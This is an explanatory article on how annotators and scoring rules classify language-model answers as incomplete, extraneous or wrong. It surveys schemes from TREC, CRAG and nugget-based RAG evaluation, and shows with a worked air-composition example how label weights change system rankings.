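# Incomplete, extraneous and wrong answers: how people classify language-model errors, and why similarity scores miss them

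## What annotators compare, and the ways an answer can fail

Question answering is the task of replying directly to a question in ordinary language. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reply in free text, which may be two words or two paragraphs long. Evaluators usually compare each reply with an answer that people have written or approved. In most cases the two texts differ, and someone has to decide whether the difference matters and what kind of difference it is.

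A *reference answer* (many papers call it the gold answer) is text that people have written or approved. An *annotator* is a person who compares it with the *generated answer*, the model's text. Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2023) ran a typical comparison in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*. They showed annotators the question, the reference answer and an anonymised response, and asked whether the response was factually accurate and met the need behind the question. Two graduate students judged each response, and a third stepped in when they disagreed. The annotators judged 961 of the 1,200 responses correct.

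Comparing a generated answer with a reference answer is harder than marking a quiz because the two often differ in length. In two of the three datasets that Adlakha and colleagues used, the reference answers average little more than two words, and in the third about eleven. Chatbots tend to write whole sentences, so their answers usually contain something that the reference lacks. *Towards Robust Evaluation* (Srivastava and Memon, 2024) separates short-form questions, which ask for a checkable fact, from long-form ones, such as how a car engine works. Long-form questions make the comparison harder because the reference is only one of many good answers.

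### Five answers to one question

An *incomplete answer* is correct in what it states but omits something the question requires. *Extraneous content* is anything beyond what the question requires, and it may be true and harmless, true but distracting, or false. A *wrong answer* gives a false response to the question itself or contradicts the reference answer.

Take this question: which two gases make up most of dry air, and in what shares? The reference answer is "Nitrogen, about 78%, and oxygen, about 21%". A model might produce any of these:

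| No. | Generated answer | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N2 at 78 percent, then O2 at 21 percent | Correct paraphrase |
| 2 | Nitrogen and oxygen | Incomplete |
| 3 | Nitrogen, about 78%, oxygen, about 21%, and argon, about 1% | Correct, with a true addition |
| 4 | Nitrogen, about 78%, oxygen, about 21%, and methane, about 1% | Correct on the question, with a false addition |
| 5 | Oxygen, about 78%, and nitrogen, about 21% | Wrong |

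"Nitrogen and oxygen" is incomplete only because the question asks for shares. If it didn't, this answer would be complete and the percentages in answer 1 would be extraneous. The question determines what an answer must include. The reference answer is a guide to that, but sometimes a poor one, because its writer may have included more than the question needs.

The argon and methane answers differ by a single word, and the reference answer mentions neither gas, so an annotator has to know some chemistry or look it up to choose between them. ESF's *Atmospheric Composition*, a table from a New York college of environmental science, lists argon at 0.934% of dry air, so "about 1%" is fine. For methane, NOAA's *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6* gives a global average of about 1,940 parts per billion in February 2026, or roughly 0.0002%, so answer 4 overstates it by a factor of about five thousand.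 Annotators can often spot an omission or a contradiction by comparing the two answers, but they need another source to check whether an addition is true.

Answer 5 contains both right gases and both right numbers, but it is wrong because both of its *claims* are false. A claim is a single statement that one can judge true or false by itself.

An answer can also have more than one fault. "Nitrogen, about 78%, and methane, about 1%" leaves out oxygen and makes a false claim about methane. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), annotators recorded both faults when an answer to a question about research papers was incomplete and incorrect.

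### Why "right" and "wrong" are too few labels

Many evaluations still use two labels, with a rule for borderline cases. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) counts a response as correct if it contains at least one of the reference answers. Annotators need not check any other claims unless they are so nonsensical that they invalidate the whole response. Under that rule, the methane answer passes along with the paraphrase. "Nitrogen and oxygen" presumably fails along with the answer that swaps the shares.

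A third label does not necessarily help. Annotators for *SMILE* (2025) could choose "clearly incorrect", "unclear" or "clearly correct", but were instructed to pick "clearly correct" whenever a response answered the question, even if its other information "may or may not be factual". In the example, which uses a picture of a soda, the reference answer is "Coca-Cola", and the response goes on to describe the drink's worldwide sales and its sixty-odd flavours, details that annotators do not have to check.

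Such rules are defensible if the evaluator wants to know whether the model could find the answer, and they save a lot of checking. They are much less useful to someone who cares what a reader will believe afterwards, since a reader of answer 4 learns the right two gases but also gets a badly mistaken idea about methane. In *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) object to accept-or-reject labels because they obscure the type of error, especially when a model mixes correct content with further explanation. Suppose a question asks for three cities in Europe. A model that names only two has left something out. A model that names three and adds where they are has elaborated, and one that includes a city from another continent has added a falsehood. Yotkova and colleagues want a different label for each of these, and theirs is one of several published schemes with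 more than two labels.

Omissions can be serious errors. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* reports that some omissions left a response that looked plausible but was unusable in practice. In one case, the question asked for the main limitations of a research approach, and the answer left out the approach's exponential scaling, which was the main limitation and the cause of all the other computational concerns. When ten experts assessed answers without being told what to look for, all of them raised some form of incompleteness.

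A catch-all label such as "partially correct" doesn't solve the problem either. One annotator could reasonably give it to "Nitrogen and oxygen" and another to the methane answer, and a reader of the totals could not tell whether an answer had left out a percentage or invented one.

### The TREC labels

People graded answers this way well before language models could write them. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a workshop series of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), started a question-answering track in 1999. Systems searched a large collection of news articles and returned short strings of text, each paired with the document it came from. Assessors read each string and decided whether it contained an answer.

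By 2000 the assessors had three labels, which NIST's *TREC-9 Track Evaluation* lists as incorrect, correct and not supported. They marked a string "not supported" if it contained a correct answer but the accompanying document did not support that answer. Assessors used the same labels in 2001. NIST's *Human Judgments* adds that an answer had to be responsive, had to include appropriate units, and could not result from "answer stuffing", which means packing candidates into the string in the hope that one is right.

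Despite the ban on stuffing, assessors accepted some cluttered answers. One question in 2001 asked which American river is nicknamed Big Muddy. Voorhees, in *Evaluating the Evaluation* (2003), lists strings that assessors accepted as correct. The list begins with "the Mississippi" and includes "Known; Mississippi; US,; Minnesota;Gulf Mexico".

NIST had already thought of demanding exact answers in 2000, but according to NIST's *TREC-9 Track Specifics* it gave up the plan because it could not find a reasonable definition of one. Two years later it went ahead. Voorhees, in *Overview of the TREC 2002 Question Answering Track*, states the new requirement: a string had to consist of "nothing more or less than an answer". Assessors now chose among four labels:

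- *wrong*: the string contains no correct answer, or does not respond to the question;
- *not supported*: the string contains a correct answer, but the document does not support it;
- *not exact*: the string contains a correct answer and the document supports it, but the string holds more than the answer or lacks a piece of it;
- *right*: the string is exactly a correct answer, and the document supports it.

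The "not exact" label covered both omissions and additions. On the air question, an assessor would probably have given it to "Nitrogen and oxygen", the argon answer and the methane answer. All three would have scored zero, as would the swapped answer, because only answers labelled "right" counted. Under the guidelines, even a correct answer was inexact if the string also included a good justification. Combining omissions and additions did little harm to TREC's purpose of ranking systems against each other, but it means the 2002 labels cannot show how often systems gave too little information and how often they gave too much.

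Assessors also found it hard to agree on what counted as "exact". Three assessors judged every response independently. Of the responses that at least one of them judged something other than wrong, they disagreed on about half. A third of the disagreements were between "right" and "not exact". For the question of whom Tom Cruise was married to, assessors disagreed on whether "Kidman" was enough and whether "actress Nicole Kidman" was too much.

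A later TREC exercise, the LiveQA track, did distinguish incomplete answers from wrong ones. Its four grades include "correct but incomplete", but none for a correct answer that adds something false. *A Question-Entailment Approach to Question Answering* (2019) reuses these grades for medical questions.

### Correctness and faithfulness

TREC's "not supported" label raises an issue that has grown with newer systems, many of which search for relevant passages and give them to the language model along with the question. Annotators can then judge both the answer's *correctness*, meaning whether it answers the question truly, and its *faithfulness*, meaning whether the supplied passages support what it states.

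An answer can be correct but unsupported by the passages the model was given, or supported but incorrect. In an example from Adlakha and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was asked where the band One Direction is from. The reference answer is "London, England", but the model gave London and added Mullingar, an Irish town. The addition is true, so a check on correctness alone will miss that the passages did not support it. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026) describes this as reciting a fact the model knew rather than one it read, and calls it the failure that a retrieval system exists to prevent.

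*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the novel *1984* to illustrate the opposite case, an answer that is faithful to its source but wrong. The supplied document gives 1949 as the year of publication, and the model answers that Orwell wrote the book in 1949. He wrote it in 1948, and Ma and colleagues attribute the error to over-reliance on a correct but misleading source. A strict annotator might object that the document never supported the answer, since it gives the year the book was published, not the year it was written. A document that is mistaken or out of date makes a clearer example. If a handbook had swapped the shares of nitrogen and oxygen, answer 5 would be faithful to it but still wrong. TREC's assessors in 2000 would have accepted that answer, because their rules allowed any answer the document supported, even when the document was wrong.

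*Orbit AI* (2026) points out that a refusal can be faithful but incorrect if it acknowledges that evidence is missing and so doesn't answer a question that had an answer.

The choice between the two standards affects how annotators treat extraneous content. Adlakha and colleagues judge correctness only on the part of a response that bears directly on the question. If someone asks for the capital of Canada and the model adds Ottawa's population, they leave the population to the test of faithfulness, because checking every added fact is hard without an all-knowing source. This is practical, but it uses faithfulness as a proxy for truth, which can mislead. If the passage lists only nitrogen and oxygen, the argon and the methane are equally unfaithful, although one addition is true and the other false.

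Ma and colleagues had people judge both, which is more expensive. One annotator marked whether each sentence of an answer was faithful to the documents. A different annotator then decided whether the sentence was true, using web searches and reference works, and wrote a short rationale. About 13% of the roughly 93,000 sentences were incorrect. The categories in the table of five answers are judgements of correctness in this sense, so an annotator who has only the documents cannot always assign them.

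### Scores in place of annotators

All this takes time, so evaluators often let a program compare the two texts. Some programs count the words the answers share. Others use a model to turn each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts on similar topics have embeddings that lie close together, so the program measures how close the two embeddings are, usually by *cosine similarity*. Both methods produce a single number for how alike the texts are.

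Extraneous content led early programs of this kind to misgrade responses. Qaviar, a grader from 2000, scored responses to TREC questions by recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the response. Its developers sampled 990 responses in *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* and found 72 on which the program and the TREC assessor disagreed. Many of the program's mistakes were on responses that contained all or part of the correct answer, but with so much other text that a user might not have found it.

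More recent scores also have flaws. Yotkova and colleagues warn that similarity measures may reward an answer that contradicts the reference and penalise a correct paraphrase. The air question shows how easily this can happen when a measure counts shared words. Answer 5 is wrong but uses exactly the words of the reference answer in a different order, while answer 1 is right but shares only the two numbers with it.

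## Choosing the categories and their weights

The five categories in the air example are one way to classify answers, and published schemes divide them differently. Anyone choosing a scheme has to decide which faults get their own category and how many points each category earns when the labels are converted to a score. The choice of points can change which of two systems scores higher, even when everyone agrees on the labels.

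### Four labels and a penalty for wrong answers

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *CRAG*, tested systems that search for information before they answer. Their benchmark, a standard set of test questions, has 4,409 questions on finance, sport, music, film and general topics. Human graders give each answer one of four labels:

| Label | Definition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Answers the question correctly and contains nothing made up | 1 |
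| Acceptable | Gives a useful answer, perhaps with minor errors that do not harm its usefulness | 0.5 |
| Missing | Says "I don't know", is empty, or asks the user to clarify the question | 0 |
| Incorrect | Gives wrong or irrelevant information | −1 |

The average over all questions is the system's "truthfulness".

In CRAG, "missing" means that the system gave no answer. CRAG has no label for an answer that leaves something out, so a grader could call "Nitrogen and oxygen" acceptable because it is useful, or incorrect because it ignores half the question. Those two labels are 1.5 points apart. The methane answer is also hard to label. It can't be perfect, since the methane figure is made up, so the grader has to decide whether a false aside makes the answer less useful.

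A separate label for refusals does affect a model's score. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* marks a refusal as incorrect, whereas CRAG scores it above a wrong answer. Among the commercial assistants that Yang and colleagues graded in 2024, ChatGPT Plus gave perfect answers to 59.8% of questions and Meta's system to 52.5%. Their truthfulness scores were nearly identical, at 41.5% and 41.4%, because Meta's system declined far more often and was wrong on only 16.0% of questions, compared with 25.0% for ChatGPT Plus.

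For automatic grading, Yang and colleagues merge "perfect" and "acceptable" into one label worth a full point. Applying that rule to the human labels would raise the two scores to 48.1% and 46.2%, and answers with minor errors would get the same score as flawless ones.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has a label for partially correct answers but gives them no credit. In one question, which is about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. The index subtracts the number of incorrect answers from the number of correct ones and divides by the number of questions, so "25" gets the same score as "I'm not certain". This is reasonable for questions that require a short, exact answer and state the format, but it would be harsh on a long answer that got nine points out of ten.

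A score of zero can also rank near the top. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth among the 36 they tested.

### Eight ordered classes

Yotkova and colleagues use eight classes, which they put in order from most to least correct:

| Class | Definition | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Identical to the reference answer | 6 |
| Equivalent | The same meaning in different words | 6 |
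| Alternative-correct | A different answer that is also correct | 6 |
| Overinclusive-valid | A correct answer with additional valid information | 5 |
| Partial | Only part of the required information | 4 |
| Overinclusive-invalid | A correct answer with additional incorrect information | 2 |
| Invalid | An incorrect answer | 1 |
| Contradictory | An explicit contradiction of the reference answer or of the question's premise | 0 |

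These categories are useful mainly because they separate true additions from false ones. On the air question, the argon answer is overinclusive-valid and the methane answer is overinclusive-invalid. The "alternative-correct" category also helps with questions such as the one about three European cities, where a good answer may share nothing with the reference.

The categories still miss some distinctions. Yotkova and colleagues describe valid additions as accurate and relevant, so a true but irrelevant statement has no obvious class. They group unsupported additions with false ones. Refusals have no class of their own and presumably count as invalid. "Invalid" and "contradictory" are also hard to tell apart, since almost any wrong answer to a question with one right answer contradicts the reference. An evaluator who doesn't need that distinction could merge the two classes. Merging the top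 three as well would leave the five categories of the air example.

The order of the classes is partly a matter of choice, and Yotkova and colleagues say that users may rearrange neighbouring classes, such as "partial" and "overinclusive-valid", to suit an application. A medical service might well prefer a valid answer with extra material to an incomplete one, but a voice assistant might not. Yotkova and colleagues use the ranks to test whether similarity scores put answers in the right order. The size of the gap between two ranks, such as 4 and 2, doesn't affect that test, so the ranks are not weights.

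They also tried the classes on real answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-8B each answered 1,000 questions from school and undergraduate tests, and human annotators assigned every answer to one class. The published counts add up to 999 for each model:

| Class | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 111 | 48 | 84 |
| Equivalent | 268 | 296 | 232 |
| Alternative-correct | 235 | 242 | 102 |
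| Overinclusive-valid | 213 | 225 | 114 |
| Partial | 37 | 73 | 251 |
| Overinclusive-invalid | 6 | 16 | 7 |
| Invalid | 123 | 91 | 206 |
| Contradictory | 6 | 8 | 3 |

A quarter of Gemini's answers were incomplete, against 4% of GPT-4o's. If the only labels were right and wrong, the comparison would depend on how incomplete answers were labeled. If incomplete answers count as wrong and answers with true additions count as right, GPT-4o gets 83% right, Qwen 81% and Gemini 53%. If incomplete answers also count as right, the figures are 86%, 88% and 78%, which puts Qwen first and removes most of Gemini's deficit.

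False additions were rare, but that may not hold for other models or prompts. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026. More importantly, the prompt specified exam-style answers "free of elaboration" and no longer than three sentences, which left the models little room to add anything. Even so, more than a fifth of the answers from GPT-4o and Qwen contained true additions. The demand for brevity may also have encouraged omissions, but the experiment had no second prompt for comparison.

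### A schema built from scientists' complaints

Yotkova and colleagues defined their classes before labelling answers. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, started with scientists' complaints about answers. Two scientists on the team wrote questions about their own papers, in aeroacoustics and non-destructive testing. A search system built on Mixtral, an open model that is now old, answered them, giving 68 question-answer pairs. The scientists commented on every answer.

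The two scientists and a model developer then went through the comments line by line and gave each problem a short descriptive code. They arrived at 49 codes, of which only 20 were common to the scientists and the developer. In three two-hour meetings the whole team grouped the codes into seven categories, which in the final schema hold 20 numbered error patterns:

- *incorrect answers*, from entirely wrong ones to ones with a few wrong details;
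- *hallucinations*, such as invented terms, numbers or citations;
- *incomplete answers*, with major omissions or missing details;
- *question interpretation*, where the model misreads the question or answers a different one;
- *synthesis issues*, where it fails to combine several papers properly;
- *formatting issues*, which include wordiness and wrong notation;
- *system failures*, such as a search that misses the relevant passage.

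The team dropped the code "misleading". Many different errors can mislead a reader, so they decided that the code described a consequence of errors rather than a kind of error. Defining categories by the error itself and not by its consequences is a good rule. CRAG's "acceptable" label does not follow this rule, because graders have to predict whether an error will harm the answer's usefulness.

Ten more scientists then checked the schema, each on three of their own papers. They first criticised the answers freely, then worked through a list of questions based on the schema. Their free comments covered all seven categories. The list helped most with errors that are hard to see. Only one scientist noticed made-up citation details without it, and several more found them with it. Annotators may therefore overlook a fault if they have no category for it.

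Martin-Boyle and colleagues treat correctness and completeness as separate questions, which gives four combinations. Applied to the air question, they look like this:

| | Complete | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | N2 at 78 percent, then O2 at 21 percent | Nitrogen and oxygen |
| **Incorrect** | Oxygen, about 78%, and nitrogen, about 21% | Oxygen, about 78% |

They give two reasons for keeping the questions apart. Incorrect answers have a *precision* problem, meaning some of what they state is false, while incomplete answers have a *recall* problem, meaning they leave out things they should state. The remedies also differ. A developer might address false statements by checking citations and numbers, and omissions by prompting for more detail or extracting tables more carefully.

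The methane answer fits badly into this grid. It covers everything the question requires but contains a false statement, so it would fall under "incorrect but complete" with the swapped answer. But Martin-Boyle and colleagues reserve that combination for errors that make an answer impossible to use, and a reader could still take the right gases and shares from the methane answer. The full schema has a related problem with true additions, because it lists superfluous content as a kind of incorrect answer and wordiness as a formatting issue. Anyone who adds up the seven categories will count some needlessly long but true answers as incorrect.

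### Rubrics that merge opposite faults

Many evaluators use a short numerical scale, on which a middle score often covers unrelated faults. In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026), two evaluators scored answers to 96 questions about a telecommunications business from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the answer was factual and relevant, with the right amount of detail. A 4 meant it was factual but lacked useful information or contained too much unimportant information. A 3 meant it had small errors or said "I don't know" when the answer was available. A 2 meant it was factually incorrect, and a 1 meant it was off topic.

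An answer that is too short and an answer that is too long can therefore both get a 4. This is awkward because Brabant uses the scores to judge automatic measures. A measure that marks down only omissions and one that marks down only padding are compared with the same scores, and neither can match them well. Brabant also averages the two evaluators' scores, so a 4 may mean that one gave a 5 and the other a 3.

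Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ragR*, used a three-point scale for how well an answer addresses the question. Annotators gave 0.5 if the answer "omitted an important component, or contained substantial irrelevant material", among other faults, so the rating doesn't distinguish incomplete answers from extraneous ones. This mattered little in practice because the middle rating was rarely used. Both annotators gave the top rating to every answer in two of the three document collections. The missing distinction would have mattered more on harder questions, which would have drawn more middle ratings.

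Other scales merge different things:

- *SleuthBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about data tables, has a "partial" grade for an incomplete list and also for an answer that gets the direction of an effect right but its size wrong.
- The "unclear" label in *SMILE* covers answers that are too vague to confirm, such as "person" where the reference answer is "man".
- Cofala, Xion and colleagues (2025), in *RAGtifier*, had language models grade answers on a scale with 2 for correct and relevant, 1 for correct with irrelevant information, 0 for no answer and −1 for incorrect. The prompt tells the grader to consider how much of the reference answer is covered, but no point on the scale describes an incomplete answer.

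A vague middle label can still be better than none. *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, reports the effect of adding a "partially correct" grade to "correct" and "incorrect". Some models with less than 30% of answers correct gave many partially correct ones, often with the right concept but unfinished reasoning. The strongest models' answers received the middle grade much less often. The extra label therefore revealed a difference between weak models that the two-label score had hidden, but it did not separate omissions from errors.

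### One label or several marks

The biggest choice is whether to give each answer one label from an ordered list or to mark each kind of fault separately. For example, the answer "Nitrogen and oxygen, plus methane at about 1%" leaves out the shares of nitrogen and oxygen and adds a false claim about methane. With the eight classes, an annotator has to label it either partial or overinclusive-invalid, and the other fault goes unrecorded. Yotkova and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

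Using one label has advantages, since annotators make only one decision per answer and the totals add up to 100%, which makes them easy to read. If the labels are ordered by severity, a tester can also check directly whether a similarity score falls as the answers get worse. If the budget allows only one label, the guidelines should state which fault to record when an answer has two, and the natural choice is the more serious one. Readers then need to know that "incomplete" means "incomplete and otherwise fine", and that its total understates how often the model leaves things out.

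Separate marks avoid this problem. In the LiveRAG competition for question-answering systems, which Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025) describe in *SIGIR 2025*, annotators marked each answer from 0 to 2 on coverage, relatedness and quality. Coverage measured how many of the reference answer's vital claims appeared, relatedness measured how much of the answer bore on the question, and quality included such things as length and fluency. An answer that is too short loses marks for coverage, while one full of irrelevant material loses marks for relatedness.

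Even so, none of those three marks measures whether an added claim is true. The methane answer covers the whole reference answer, and methane is relevant to what air contains, so the answer could get full marks for both coverage and relatedness. Carmel and colleagues did check whether the retrieved passages supported each answer, but they used a language model to do it.

Marks can also overlap. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) has a yes-or-no mark for omission, meaning that an answer leaves out required, clinically relevant facts. The same grading prompt has a separate item for unfinished output, which includes giving only part of a list that should be exhaustive. An incomplete list could count under both, and the totals would then include the same fault twice.

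Separate marks take longer, and each one gives annotators another chance to disagree. In return, an evaluator can turn them into single labels later, under any rule, whereas nobody can recover separate marks from single labels. That makes them the safer choice when the answers are expensive to read and the purpose may change. Three marks cover the distinctions in the air example:

| Generated answer | Response to the question | Anything required missing? | Extra content |
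|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen and oxygen | Right | Yes | None |
| Nitrogen, about 78%, oxygen, about 21%, and argon, about 1% | Right | No | True |
| Nitrogen, about 78%, oxygen, about 21%, and methane, about 1% | Right | No | False |
| Oxygen, about 78%, and nitrogen, about 21% | Wrong | No | None |
| Nitrogen and oxygen, plus methane at about 1% | Right | Yes | False |

A fourth mark for refusals is worth adding if the models may decline to answer.

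### Turning labels into a score

Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions. System A gives 60 correct answers, 30 incomplete ones and 10 wrong ones. System B gives 65 correct answers, 5 incomplete ones, 20 that are correct but contain a false addition, and 10 wrong ones. Which is better depends on the points:

| Rule | Incomplete | False addition | Wrong | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
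| Only fully correct answers count | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 65 |
| False additions are ignored | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60 | 85 |
| Half credit for both middle classes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 75 | 77.5 |
| Half credit for incomplete answers, a charge for anything false | 0.5 | −1 | −1 | 65 | 37.5 |

If incomplete and extraneous answers each earn half credit, A scores 60 + 15 = 75 and B scores 65 + 2.5 + 10 = 77.5. If incomplete answers still earn half credit but each false addition and each wrong answer loses a point, A scores 60 + 15 − 10 = 65 and B scores 65 + 2.5 − 20 − 10 = 37.5. B goes from leading by 2.5 points to trailing by 27.5, although the labels are the same.

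Which system scores higher depends on the points given to an incomplete answer (*x*) and to an answer with a false addition (*y*). Both systems have ten wrong answers, so the weight given to those doesn't affect the difference between their scores. A scores higher when 60 + 30*x* is greater than 65 + 5*x* + 20*y*, which simplifies to *y* < 1.25*x* − 0.25. If incomplete answers earn half a point, A scores higher when answers with a false addition earn less than 0.375.

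Evaluators who rank the categories in the same order can still pick different winners if their weights differ. For example, both might give an incomplete answer 0.5 points, while one gives an answer with a false addition 0.4 and the other gives it 0.3.

With CRAG's scores, the winner can depend on how graders interpret one label. When graders call all the incomplete answers acceptable, B wins 67.5 to 65 if they also call the false additions acceptable, but loses 65 to 37.5 if they call those additions incorrect.

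The usual argument for penalising falsehoods more than omissions is that they do more harm. Yang and colleagues penalise made-up answers because these can ruin users' trust. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, argue that equal scores would treat a cautious answer and a confidently wrong one alike. The argument is sound for many omissions, because a reader who asked for shares and got only the names of two gases can see what is missing and ask again. It is weaker when the reader can't see the gap. Martin-Boyle and colleagues found that subtle omissions could be as harmful as major ones, because the answer still looked informative enough. A fixed half point for every incomplete answer is too generous in such cases.

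Chen and colleagues deal with part of this by weighting the missing content. They break each question's ideal answer into checks and sort the checks into three tiers, with weights of 0.6 for content the answer must contain, 0.3 for valuable content and 0.1 for background. A model judge, a language model prompted to grade, decides whether the answer meets each check, partially meets it, misses it or contradicts it. If *M*, *P*, *S* and *C* are the numbers of checks with each verdict, the score for a tier is

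(*M* + 0.5*P* − 2*C*) / (*M* + *P* + *S* + 2*C*).

Contradictions appear in both halves of the fraction, so each one removes credit and also counts as two checks.

Suppose the air question has four essential checks: nitrogen, its share, oxygen and its share. "Nitrogen and oxygen" meets two and misses two, so it scores 2/4, or 0.5. The answer that swaps the shares meets two and contradicts two, so it scores (2 − 4)/(2 + 4), or about −0.33. The penalty puts the wrong answer below the incomplete one, as intended, but the scores depend on how finely the checks divide the content. With only two checks, "nitrogen at about 78%" and "oxygen at about 21%", the swapped answer contradicts both and scores −1, while "Nitrogen and oxygen" partially meets both and still scores 0.5.

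The methane answer scores a perfect 1 either way, because no check covers methane. Chen and colleagues set out to measure whether an answer contains the required content, and checking for that content doesn't detect false statements about anything else. An evaluator who wants to penalize false additions has to look for them separately and give them their own weight. Publishing the count in each category next to the score also helps, because readers who would have chosen different weights can then recalculate the score.

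## Deciding whether an answer is incomplete

To call an answer incomplete, an annotator needs to know what a complete one would contain. It is best to write this down before reading any generated answers, because a fluent answer can easily give the impression that it covers everything. The procedure has three steps:

1. List what the question requires, one item per line. Start from the reference answer, remove anything the question doesn't ask for, and add anything it does ask for that the reference lacks.
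2. Read the generated answer and mark each item present, partly present or absent. Go by meaning, so that "N2" counts as nitrogen.
3. For each absent item, decide whether the absence matters. It does if the person who asked would have to ask again, or would come away with a mistaken idea.

The air question requires four items: nitrogen, oxygen and the share of each. Answer 2, "Nitrogen and oxygen", leaves out both shares. The question explicitly asks for them, so the answer is incomplete. The third step is harder when the question is less explicit. If the reference answer had also said that the percentages are by volume, most people who ask the question wouldn't need that detail, but a chemist might, since the shares by weight are different.

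### Vital items and useful items

TREC introduced a version of this procedure in 2003, for questions that asked for a definition. It brought the method back in 2024 for a track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which systems search before they answer. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. An assessor reads the relevant documents and lists *nuggets*, which are facts small enough for a yes-or-no decision about whether an answer contains them. A nugget is "vital" if a good answer must contain it and "okay" if it is worth having but not essential. The assessor then reads each answer and labels every nugget "support" if the answer contains all of it, "partial support" if it contains some of it, and "not support" if it contains none.

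The labels are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 points. If *V* is the total for the vital nuggets, *O* the total for the okay ones, and *v* and *o* the numbers of nuggets of each kind, then

- the vital score is *V* / *v*;
- the weighted score is (*V* + 0.5*O*) / (*v* + 0.5*o*).

Each score also has a strict version, in which partial support gets no credit. The track's main measure is the strict vital score, the share of vital nuggets that the answer contains in full.

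One question was how African rulers contributed to the "triangle trade", which carried enslaved people across the Atlantic. The assessor's list had 6 vital nuggets and 12 okay ones. In one long answer by GPT-4o, the assessor found only one vital nugget, that rulers sold slaves to European traders, and four okay ones, including that they received firearms in return. The strict vital score is 1/6, or about 0.17, and the weighted score is (1 + 2) / (6 + 6), or 0.25.

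That marking looks harsh, because the answer describes rulers taking captives to the coast but got no credit for the vital nugget that the rulers transported captives to coastal slave forts. The assessor could easily have defended marking it as partial support, which would have raised the ordinary vital score to 0.25 and left the strict one unchanged.

The division into vital and okay nuggets is also debatable. In its draft nuggets for the same question, GPT-4o rated as vital the fact that rulers sold war captives, criminals and debtors. The assessor's edited list has a separate nugget for each group, all rated okay. GPT-4o rated the transport to the forts okay, but the assessor rated it vital.

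Good lists take a long time to make. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports that assessors needed about two and a half hours per question to write a list from scratch, and about an hour to edit one that a model had drafted. The lists averaged 14 nuggets, of which about 60% were vital.

Assessors rarely chose "partial support", which made up 3.5% of their labels on lists written from scratch and 6.6% on edited ones. They need the label less when each item is a single fact. If each item on the air question's list instead combines a gas with its share, "Nitrogen and oxygen" gets a strict score of 0, the same as an off-topic answer.

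All these scores measure only what an answer leaves out, so they favour long answers. In Pradeep and colleagues' 2024 results, longer answers generally contained more vital nuggets, although answers of the same length still varied a lot.

### Broad questions

The 2025 track used longer questions, of two or three sentences. One asked about the impact of sport on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and about the effects of new equipment, training and attitudes. The organisers divided each question into themes, nine in this case, and assigned every nugget to a theme (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). An answer covers a theme if it fully contains at least one of that theme's nuggets.

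This second measure is more lenient. In a worked example with five nuggets, the answer fully contains only one of the three vital ones, so its strict vital score is 0.33. But it covers two of the four themes that the nuggets belong to, so its theme coverage is 0.50. An answer that touches on every theme scores well on the theme measure, even if it gives only one fact about each.

NIST's assessors edited the lists and judged the answers by hand for 22 questions and 20 sets of answers. The best set scored 0.39 for vital nuggets and 0.70 for themes. If missing one vital nugget made an answer incomplete, nearly every answer in the track would have been incomplete, making the label useless for comparing systems. For broad questions with a length limit (here 400 words), the share of vital nuggets present is more informative than a label. The label works better for questions with a few definite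 requirements, like the one about air.

The LiveRAG competition's coverage mark, from 0 to 2, is a quicker way to judge how much of the reference answer is present. Carmel and colleagues report average marks between 1.09 and 1.62 for the 13 leading teams, on 105 questions. Every team scored lower on coverage than on relatedness, the mark for keeping to the question, which suggests that omissions were a bigger problem than irrelevant material. But a single mark doesn't record which claims were missing, so nobody can check whether two annotators who both gave a 1 noticed the same gap.

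### Kinds of omission

Annotators find more omissions if they know what to look for. The table below lists kinds of omission from the schema that Martin-Boyle and colleagues built from scientists' comments. The questions are adapted from their checklist, and the last column shows how many of ten scientists noticed each kind before seeing the checklist.

| Kind of omission | Question for the annotator | Noticed unprompted |
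|---|---|---|
| Missed main point | Is the source's central point on this question absent? | 8 |
| Lacking details | Do the general statements have enough detail to support them? | 8 |
| Incomplete definition | Does each definition include everything essential? | 6 |
| Ignored section | Did the answer need a section of the source that it doesn't use? | 4 |
| Incomplete references | Are important citations or sources absent? | 2 |
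| Ignored paper | If several sources are relevant, does the answer draw on all of them? | 1 |
| Gap in a timeline | Is an important event absent from a sequence? | 0 |

Another check on the list is whether the answer deals with every part of a multi-part question. The schema puts this check under misread questions, but it belongs here because it identifies "Nitrogen and oxygen" as incomplete.

Missing the main point is usually the most serious kind of incompleteness, as when the model failed to mention the exponential scaling. An incomplete definition is easier to overlook. One scientist asked what constraints an optimisation used, and the model listed thrust, rolling moment and pitching moment. All three were right, but the model left out the limits on the design variables, which the scientist considered an important part of the problem.

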